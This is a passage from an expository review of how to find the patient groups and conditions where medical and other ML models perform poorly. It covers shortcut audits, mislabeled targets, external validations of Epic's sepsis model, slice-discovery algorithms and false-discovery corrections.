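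Cancer is more common at one clinic, so a network could guess the clinic by recognising cancer, as a good model should. To prevent this, the researchers train one network on only malignant pictures and another on only benign ones. Every picture in a set then has the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis can't reveal the clinic.

These are the scores for the ISIC pictures:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
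|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest risk of becoming shortcuts are unrelated to the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes are proxies for the type of camera or the clinic.

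In the two-clinic example, a utility of 0.05 would correspond to a sizeable difference in cancer rates, about 63% against 37%. To test how much an association of that strength could harm a model, the researchers added an artificial mark to the pictures. They varied how closely the mark agreed with the diagnosis and trained a model at each level, then tested the models on pictures where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the test reversed the association. In a new clinic, the association is more likely to disappear than to reverse.

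The team also tried the tool on 5,201 passages from medical records, which annotators had labelled for whether the wording stigmatised the patient. In two of the three labelling tasks, the clinical department had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on the department could still perform differently by race or sex, because departments differ in whom they treat. All the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black.

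A third dataset held the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. A missing value may reflect the habits of a hospital's staff as much as the patient's condition, but a model can still learn from it. For some attributes in this dataset, the worst-case loss was again as much as 0.2 AUC.

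But a high score doesn't show that an attribute is misleading. Ventilator use is easy to detect in an intensive-care record, and it may be valid evidence that a patient is in danger. Drenkow and colleagues accept that experts have to decide which high-scoring attributes are reasonable evidence and which are flaws in the dataset. They describe their results as hypotheses for later tests.

The claim that G-AUDIT would automatically find shortcuts such as watermarks and chest drains, which earlier researchers had found by looking through images, needs a qualification because the tool can score only the attributes on its list. The ISIC list has no entry for rulers or ink, so testers using G-AUDIT would miss both unless a recorded attribute happened to correlate with them. Image height worked as a stand-in for the camera only by luck. To find unrecorded attributes, testers need other methods,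 such as slice discovery.

G-AUDIT may also miss risks to groups that are almost absent from a dataset. Skin colour has the lowest utility in the table, although the review of diagnostic models reports worse performance on dark skin. Both results can be true because G-AUDIT measures whether an attribute helps to predict the diagnosis, and an attribute that is the same for nearly everyone in a dataset can't help much. Somebody therefore has to count the cases in each group as well.

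A hospital also can't run G-AUDIT on a product's training data unless the developer shares it. The hospital can audit its own records, and the audit may reveal associations that would inflate a model's measured performance in a local test.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Neither G-AUDIT nor a comparison of a model's predictions with the labels in a test set checks whether the labels themselves are good. In the best-known case of a bad label, such a comparison would have looked reassuring.

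Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Some chose the patients using a commercial algorithm that assigned everyone a risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) obtained patients' scores and medical records from a large hospital and compared Black and white patients who had the same score. The Black patients had more chronic illnesses and more severe cases of conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure.

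The developer had trained the algorithm to predict what each patient's care would cost. Cost was a convenient label because insurers record every payment and sick people generally cost more to treat. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm reproduced that difference even though race was not among its inputs. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, which reviews such problems, reports that using cost as a proxy for need led the algorithm to systematically underestimate the needs of Black patients.

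Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses. Next year's care will cost $10,000 for one and $7,000 for the other, who has trouble getting appointments (these figures are also invented). Even if an algorithm predicted both costs exactly, a hospital that offered extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 would deny it to the patient who already had trouble getting care.

Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they had a second measure of need, the patients' actual health. They also trained new versions of the algorithm on different labels. When they replaced cost with the number of active chronic illnesses, a larger share of the patients with the highest scores were Black. Obermeyer returned to the study in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode about how much American health care has progressed since.

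Someone could have suspected this weak domain from a description of the data if they knew that the label was cost and that American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. Any decent description of a dataset should state the label, but the spending difference is a fact about the health care system that no count of the training cases would have revealed.

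### Predicting behaviour from data

Biderman and colleagues argue that publishing a whole dataset, with correct labels and every attribute anyone could want, would still not be enough, because no theory yet connects what goes into training with how the finished model behaves. Researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict what a model will do. The main exception is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, which developers can forecast from the model's size and the computing budget. They have also had some success forecasting benchmark scores.

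A forecast of the overall loss does little to help find weak domains, because the loss is an average. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which the overall loss fell smoothly while particular skills improved suddenly. Researchers saw these gains only when they separated the examples by type.

The same data can also produce different models. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that differ only in those numbers sometimes behave differently, especially when a skill is just beginning to appear. The order of the data matters too, because examples that come late in training have more influence. A list of a dataset's contents includes neither the random numbers nor the order.

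Ratti and Zuchowski argue that a doctor who knows how a disease works can dismiss a ruler in an image as irrelevant, but a neural network has no theory of disease to limit which associations it picks up. They conclude that people therefore usually discover such a shortcut only after the model has started to misclassify images.

These are good objections to using a dataset to forecast performance. But someone choosing a product often doesn't need a forecast, because some gaps in the data are enough to rule out a use. Anthropic's summary lists no audio or video in the training data of Claude Opus 5, so a call centre shouldn't plan on giving it raw recordings. OpenAI collected its latest data for GPT-6 Astra by 6 August 2026, so the model will be unreliable on events after that date unless it can look them up. Users can recognise both situations in advance without a theory of how training works.

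Testers can also use knowledge of the data to decide where to look. The best evidence comes from *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the method that G-AUDIT extends. The researchers inserted artificial flaws into medical images, some of them almost invisible, and trained hundreds of models to see which flaws affected the predictions. The screening method reliably identified the harmful ones. Artificial flaws are more regular than natural ones, so the result doesn't show how many harmful natural flaws the method would miss.

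In the two-clinic example, the most informative pictures are the 100 benign lesions from the cancer clinic and the 100 malignant ones from the general clinic, because guessing from the camera gives the wrong answer for them. A model that had learned to recognise lesions would do about as well on these 200 as on the rest. The model that recognised only the camera, and scored 80% overall, would get them all wrong.

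## Testing named groups and local conditions before deployment

The most direct way to check a suspected weak domain is to run the model on cases from it and count the errors. To test by slice, evaluators choose which groups to examine, decide which kind of error matters, and report each group's result with its uncertainty. They usually start with groups they already suspect the model handles poorly, for example because of a gap in the training data or an old scanner.

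Suppose a hospital tests its scan-reading model on 50 patients over 75 who have metal implants, and the model gets 40 right. The measured accuracy is 80%. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured accuracy, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from 67% to 89%.

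Each attribute the hospital adds to a group's description makes the group smaller. In this invented test, the model is right 80% of the time in every group, so the intervals widen only because the groups shrink.

| Group | Cases | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |
| Over 75 | 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| Over 75 with an implant | 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
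| Over 75 with an implant, on the older scanner | 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |

Six attributes with three values each would split the 1,000 patients into 729 groups, averaging fewer than two patients each, and the results for some groups would look terrible by chance.

Combined groups, such as darker-skinned women, can be worth testing because a weakness may be concentrated in one of them. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The test used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, were right 88% to 94% of the time overall. But they misclassified 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women, compared with less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men.

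Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later. All three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were between 2% and 17%. These were large improvements, although a better score on the same photographs doesn't guarantee an equal improvement on other faces. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. Also in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some demographic groups than in others.

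### Choosing which errors to count

The right measure depends on what people will do with the output. For a sepsis alert, *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical models by patient group, prioritizes the share of cases missed at a fixed alarm rate, because delayed treatment can kill. Without a fixed alarm rate, a model could avoid every miss by flagging everybody. For a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital, the paper prioritizes calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual death rates. Doctors use these estimates when discussing goals of care with families, so an estimate that is too high for one group could mislead them.

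Many studies report a different measure, the AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) describes it as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three sick patients get risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy patients get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sick patient has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the model's probabilities badly wrong.

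Different measures can point to different weak groups. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, sells a widely used sepsis alert. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's alert on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They counted a score of 25 or more out of 100 as an alert.

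| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | Cases caught | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35.2% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 58.9% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.75 |

The model misses the largest share of sepsis cases among the youngest patients, but it has the most false alarms and the lowest AUROC among the oldest. The share of cases caught in the youngest group is estimated from only 54 patients, because only those with sepsis count. Its 95% interval is about 24% to 49%, still well below the 63% to 71% for the oldest. The high AUROC in young patients means that the model usually ranks those with sepsis above those without it, so a lower alert threshold for that age group would probably catch more cases with a modest increase in false alarms.

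The low AUROC in older patients is harder to interpret. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of models that predict live births after fertility treatment, notes that a group's AUROC partly reflects how much risk varies within it. If nearly everyone in a group has a similar risk, even accurate probabilities won't clearly separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The review therefore favours checking calibration within each group, which none of the 48 studies it covered had reported.

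Practitioners have to check calibration group by group because errors in opposite directions cancel out when groups are combined. Suppose a model gives 100 men and 100 women a 20% risk of an illness, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women develop it. The prediction matches the overall rate of 20%, but it is too high for men, whose rate is 10%, and too low for women, whose rate is 30%. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a case in which following a well-calibrated model is worse for men than treating nobody, and worse for women than treating everybody.

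Real models make such errors too. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) tested two models on X-ray images and found no detectable overall error in either. Yet both understated the risk by 23 to 28 percentage points in a group that made up 3% of the images. They overstated it by 5 to 8 points in another group, almost all of it front-to-back views, which hospitals often take when a patient is too ill to stand. In a different dataset, the minority was 11% of patients and the outcome was rare, so one of the study's methods had enough data to compare Black and white patients within only two groups. It flagged no gap, but with so little data, that is weak evidence that the models served both equally well.

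### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

Even a careful breakdown by group can mislead a buyer if all the test cases come from the developer's own sources. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or population that did not supply its training data. Epic's first sepsis model is a well-known example of the need for it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed and validated the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

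*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, the group an early warning is supposed to help.

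The sepsis tool scored lower than Epic had reported because the University of Michigan team measured something different, as well as testing at a different hospital. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one government agencies use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that isn't clinically meaningful. The Michigan figure was more useful for a hospital that wants earlier treatment, because an alert can't speed up treatment for a patient already on antibiotics.

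Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the developers trained this model on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also adjust it using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

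Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of the new version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. For each system, they set the alert threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
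|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic's own tests had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a reasonable guide. The new model also beat the old one in all four systems. But a hospital could not have used the AUROC to decide where to set the alert. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer.

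The last column contains a weak domain that anyone can recognise during use. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases, so an alert that catches 60% of the rest gives a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases.

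Wong, Currey and colleagues also broke down the results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance broadly followed how common sepsis was in each group. They suspect the model recognises sepsis better when patients already have it on arrival than when it develops during their stay, which would help explain why it did worse at specialist centres with more complex patients. A buyer who tested only demographic groups would not have examined that difference.

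### Trial runs that staff cannot see

In a silent trial, a model runs on a hospital's current patients, but the staff who treat them don't see its output. This lets the hospital test the product on its own patients and data systems without harming anyone if the product performs poorly. The Boston hospitals ran the standard version of Epic's alert this way for 11 weeks, without local adjustment.

It also avoids a problem that affects tests of models already in use. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) measures a model's calibration error in a group *z* as

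δ(z) = E[Y − ŝ | Z = z]

where *Y* is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and *ŝ* is the predicted risk. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30 of 100 patients will deteriorate without treatment. Doctors see the prediction and prevent 10 of those cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so δ is −0.10 and the model appears to overstate the risk by 10 percentage points. If doctors respond faster for one group than for another, the same accurate model can also appear to treat the groups unequally. When nobody sees the scores, they can't change anyone's treatment.

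Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run a silent trial of the new model because their hospitals depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. They warn that the alerts may have prompted doctors to order more of the cultures and antibiotics that defined a sepsis case, which would have inflated the measured accuracy. The effect was probably limited, because the old model had already been sending alerts and sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to the new model.

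A silent trial can still overstate a product's performance if the analysis doesn't match how staff would use it. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues first judged it once per stay, as many studies do, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated muting the alert for eight hours each time it fired, a common way to spare staff repeated alerts, though an early false alert could then block a later true one. With muting, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

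The hourly analysis is closer to what a nurse would experience, though its results depend on choices such as the eight-hour window. Neither analysis shows how staff would respond to real alerts, which a hospital can learn only by showing the alerts to staff.

### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

People can also use a model on a different continent from the one where its data was collected. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of a model that identifies high-risk pregnancies from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. The study appeared in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. The model had an AUROC of 0.964 on the Asian datasets used to develop it. The researchers then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

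| Measure | Asian data | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.964 (0.955 to 0.972) | 0.865 (0.822 to 0.905) |
| High-risk cases missed at a 20% false-alarm rate | 4.3% | 25.5% |
| Average calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

"Fail" is too strong a word for an AUROC of 0.865, which is within the range of Epic's redesigned model. The other two rows are more worrying because the model missed about six times as large a share of high-risk pregnancies at the same false-alarm rate, and its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 23 percentage points.

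Poor calibration in a new population is common and often repairable. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) took a model built on one American health survey and tested it on people from another. Among the tenth of people with the highest predicted risks, all above 50%, only 40% to 45% had diabetes. A deployer with data on local outcomes can recalibrate such a model by adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies. If the model also ranks patients badly, an adjustment that keeps them in the same order won't fix the ranking.

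The Nigerian study found signs that the model ranks risk poorly among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUROC for this group was 0.581, and it wrongly flagged two in three of the women in the group who were not at high risk. But the group included only about 127 of the 382 records, and the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.430 to 0.732, so the model could be useless or moderately helpful for these women. Either way, it is much weaker for them than its overall score suggests. A clinic could identify them from a glucose reading before relying on the model's output.

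The model's score in Nigeria also depended on its training data. Versions trained on one public collection of records scored 0.920 there, while versions trained on another scored 0.816. Nobody could have chosen between them using the 0.964 score.

### When the deployer is small

Many deployers could not run tests like these and often rely on the vendor's figures instead. Three hospitals near Boston needed 11 weeks to collect 54 sepsis cases in patients under 34. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need about two years to collect that many. Someone also has to confirm which patients had sepsis, which can take doctors a lot of time. The smaller hospital might then have nobody able to analyse the results.

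Small deployers could pool their results. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the same analysis separately in each of four health systems and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. Pooling is most useful for groups that are rare everywhere, such as young adults with sepsis. It is less useful for setting an alert threshold, because the four systems needed thresholds between 14 and 37 and an average would have suited few of them. One large contributor can also dominate the pooled data for a group. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* left a group of neurological patients untested because a single hospital supplied more than 20% of their stays.

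A shared test service, in which one laboratory tests a product for many deployers, would address the shortage of staff. If the laboratory found that a model is unreliable on scans from an older machine, each hospital would need to check only how many of its scans come from that machine. But the laboratory can't observe local conditions, such as how quickly a hospital gets blood counts back in a patient's first hour. The hospital can measure that from its own records, without asking a doctor to decide who had sepsis.

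The easiest option is to test a small sample from the group that causes most concern. A hospital worried about missed sepsis in young adults can find 20 past sepsis cases in that age group and run the model on their records as they stood before the diagnosis, instead of testing thousands of random patients. If the model misses 10 of them, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 30% to 70%, which is enough to reject the product for any use that requires a miss rate of 20% or less. If the model catches all 20, the interval still reaches 16%. A hospital that tolerates at most 10% would need at least 35 cases with no misses, so a small test can expose a severe weakness much more easily than it can rule out a moderate one.

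## Searching for weak domains nobody has named

A test by group can only cover groups that somebody thought of. Slice discovery automatically searches for slices that nobody named in advance and on which a model does badly. In the scanner example, a good search would take the 10,000 test scans and the model's answers and return the 400 scans from the older machine, even if nobody had suggested that machines might matter.

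Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the task formally. Take a finished model *f* and a validation set of labelled cases held back from training. Then find a slice *S* for which

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε

Here *X* is a case, *Y* is its label, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate. The searcher chooses the margin ε, which is measured from the model's average. Whether a domain is weak depends on the tolerance, but a hospital can choose ε to match its tolerance. If the overall error rate is 5% and the hospital tolerates 10%, a margin of five percentage points limits the search to slices that exceed the tolerance.

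The slice must also be coherent, so that a person can describe it. Without this condition the task would be trivial, because the set of all misclassified cases has an error rate of 100%. That slice would be useless, since nobody could tell whether a new case belonged to it. The main methods differ in how they get from a set of errors to a description.

### Combinations of recorded attributes

If every case comes with recorded attributes, such as the patient's age and the type of machine, a program can try combinations of them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give each combination a score:

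score = α(e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

In this formula, *e_S* is the average error in the slice, *e* is the average error overall, *n* is the total number of cases, and |S| is the number in the slice. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a high error rate counts relative to a large slice. The whole dataset always scores zero, and the program reports only slices that score higher.

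The older scanner supplies 400 of the 10,000 scans, and the error rate on those scans is 40%, compared with 5% overall. With α at 0.95, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, this group scores 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 24, or 5.45. With α at 0.5 it scores −8.5, and the program would always leave it out of the results. A practitioner who runs such a search and gets an empty list should check α before drawing any conclusion.

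Fourteen attributes with ten values each define about 380 trillion possible slices. SliceLine can skip most of them because adding a condition never makes a slice larger. If the minimum size is 100 and only 90 scans come from the older machine and show patients over 75, every narrower version of that slice is also too small. SliceLine uses a similar limit on total error to skip slices that could not beat the best ones found so far. It is still guaranteed to return the highest-scoring slices. On a dataset of 32,561 rows and 14 attributes, it searched combinations of up to three attributes in 5.6 seconds. On 192 million rows, it searched combinations of up to six attributes in less than 45 minutes, using a cluster of computers.

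These experiments measured speed and didn't test whether the slices stayed weak on new data. Like G-AUDIT, SliceLine can use only recorded attributes.

### Errors that look alike

Pictures and free text often have no recorded attributes at all. Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, uses resemblance instead. A network trained on other data turns each validation case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. The program links each case to its nearest neighbours. It then gives every case a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights that maximise

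Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where *q* is 1 for two linked cases and 0 otherwise, and the weights may add up to no more than a set share of the validation set. The first sum favours cases with a high loss, and the second favours cases that are linked to each other. With λ at zero, the result would be a list of the worst errors, whatever they showed. The cases with the highest weights form the slice, and a person looks at them and works out what they have in common.

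Yu and colleagues compared methods on dcbench, a benchmark of 886 problems. Each problem pairs a trained image classifier with a known slice of data on which the classifier performs poorly. A method's score is the share of the ten most typical cases in its discovered slice that belong to the known one.

| Method | Slices from a misleading correlation | Slices of rare cases | Slices with wrong labels |
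|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

Even with the best method, four or five of the ten cases don't belong to the known slice, which makes the common feature harder to spot.

The method did find recognisable conditions in other datasets. A detector for driving scenes scored 71% on pedestrians in average precision, which accounts for both misses and false detections. It scored 54% in the discovered slice, where the sampled images were all taken at night. A chest X-ray classifier correctly classified 91% of healthy patients but only 63% of those in the discovered slice, where the sampled images were all side views.

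These figures apply only to the cases the algorithm picked. The model's accuracy on all side views of healthy patients could be quite different, because the slice may not contain typical ones. The researchers also searched healthy and ill patients separately, but a radiographer doesn't know which group a patient is in, so for them the finding means that an answer of "ill" deserves less trust on a side view.

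### Errors described in concepts

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to get the description from the model itself. They use a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts human-readable concepts and then uses them to predict its answer. For example, a skin-cancer model might first estimate whether the picture shows dark skin or an asymmetrical lesion, then use those estimates to predict whether the lesion is a melanoma.

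The search begins with the validation cases that the model misclassified. The program changes one predicted concept at a time, records how much the model's answer changes, and keeps the concepts that matter most for each class. It then groups the misclassified cases that share both the true values of these concepts and the model's predictions of them. To describe a group, it looks for the concepts that, if changed, would most affect which group a case belongs to.

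Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four image datasets, each with two known weak slices. On models that learned the concepts and the answers together, CB-SLICE's average score by the ten-case measure ranged from 83% to 100%, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino. It also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model that added two handwritten digits often misread a 3 on the right as a 2.

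In a dataset of bird photographs, most land birds appear over land and most water birds over water. Researchers usually treat land birds over water as the weak slice, though the model classified about 80% of them correctly. CB-SLICE found a narrower group within that slice, the land birds that the model mistook for medium-sized ones. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so the mistaken size and the lake in the background together led the model to misclassify these birds. A developer who collected more pictures of land birds over water without regard to size might have missed much of the problem.

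CB-SLICE works only with a concept bottleneck model, and it needs labels for every concept that might explain an error. The bird dataset has 112 such labels just for parts of the bird. A hospital that bought a finished product could not use the method unless the developer had built it around a concept bottleneck model.

Another weakness of the test results is that the scoring doesn't penalize a method for returning false slices. For each known slice, the score uses only the best match among all the slices the method returns.

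### Comparing two language models

A language model's errors are harder to count because most sentences could continue in many acceptable ways. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) therefore looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. It records the probability that each model gave to each word in a large collection of text, then appends these two numbers to a 768-number embedding that represents the word in its context.

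They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each list of numbers from a few active features. It has 3,000 features, of which about 50 are active for an average word, so a feature tends to represent one recurring pattern. The researchers scale up the two probabilities until they make up 70% of the list's total magnitude, because the other 768 numbers would otherwise outweigh them. For each feature, they collect up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. They keep the feature if the models' typical probabilities for those words differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Another language model describes each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

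Tjuatja and Neubig compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, models from 2023 and 2024, on about 80 million words. The usual overall measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The two 7-billion-parameter models scored 9.86 and 9.80, so they would have looked almost identical to a buyer. Yet comparisons between the two families produced more distinct features than any other comparisons. Llama did better on quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo on commas and other kinds of spacing. The chat version of the small Llama model had a much worse perplexity than the original, 13.9 against 9.9, but did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them.

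To test whether such differences appear in the models' own writing, the researchers made eight predictions about which of the larger models would use a given string of characters more often. They checked the predictions against 500 texts from each model, and six held at the 5% significance level.

A company choosing between two models could use these results to decide what to test, but they don't show that either model is weak in a domain. They don't include an error rate, and one model can predict legal text better than another while both are too unreliable for legal work. The method also requires each model's probability for every word, which a company can't get if it can only send questions and read answers.

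### Two hundred slices and ten false alarms

A search tests far more slices than a person would, so it has many more chances to flag one by mistake. Suppose it tests 200 slices that are no worse than average, each at the 5% level, which means each has a 5% chance of being flagged anyway. It will flag about ten of them. If five other slices really are weak and the search catches four, it will list about 14 slices as weak, and about ten of those will be false alarms.

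Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely with SliceLine because it returns only a few slices, usually sets a large minimum size, and leaves people to inspect the results with the help of statistical tests. A large minimum size does reduce the risk, but returning only a few slices doesn't, because the highest of 200 scores are the ones most likely to be partly due to luck.

Statisticians have standard corrections for this problem of multiple comparisons. These corrections use a p-value for each slice, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the slice had no real weakness. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at a 5% level, each of 200 slices would need a p-value below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real weaknesses.

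The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *r* for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r / L

and accepts the *r* findings up to that rank. Under suitable conditions, the false share of the accepted findings, averaged over many searches, stays below *q*. The eight predictions about Llama and OLMo show the difference between the two methods. The sixth-smallest p-value was 0.03, which is below 0.05 × 6/8, or 0.0375, so all six findings survive Benjamini–Hochberg. Only three survive Bonferroni.

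Some newer tools include such a correction. Siegl and colleagues' SubROC program searches recorded attributes for groups with an unusually high or low AUC. The researchers use one part of the data to find groups and another to test them. They compare each group with 1,000 random sets of the same size and balance of positive and negative cases, then apply a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid when the groups overlap.

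### An audit with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses decoys to estimate the number of false alarms. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between the questions that have it and those that don't. It then makes decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has no real connection with the errors, so any difference it shows is due to chance.

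If *L* real properties and *K* decoys are in play, and *R* real properties and *D* decoys show a difference above some threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

(L / K) × D / R

Suppose eight of 40 properties and two of 100 decoys exceed a threshold of 20 percentage points. The estimate is 40/100 × 2/8, or 10%. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at 10% or less. It then checks the selected properties on questions it has not used before, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

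Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions with a weakness they had built in. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. It was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties. Five of these involved long chains, so they amount to one finding. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows came late in the tables.

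They then applied JANUS to samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, where nobody knew the true pattern. None of the seven eligible properties survived on MuSiQue, and none of the 41 survived on LongBench v2. SliceLine, run on the same answers, returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, where the overall rate was 51%. JANUS tested a different list of candidates, so its results don't rule out these groups, and some could be real. But unchecked results can mislead. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, questions dense in names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the data used for the search, but only 5 points lower in new data.

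The decoys had no advantage over the older method. Benjamini–Hochberg at the 10% level selected the same six properties in the first test and none in the other two. Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any finding would be false, and counted how often each method still confirmed one.

| Data | JANUS | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 3.3% | 1.4% |
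| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% |
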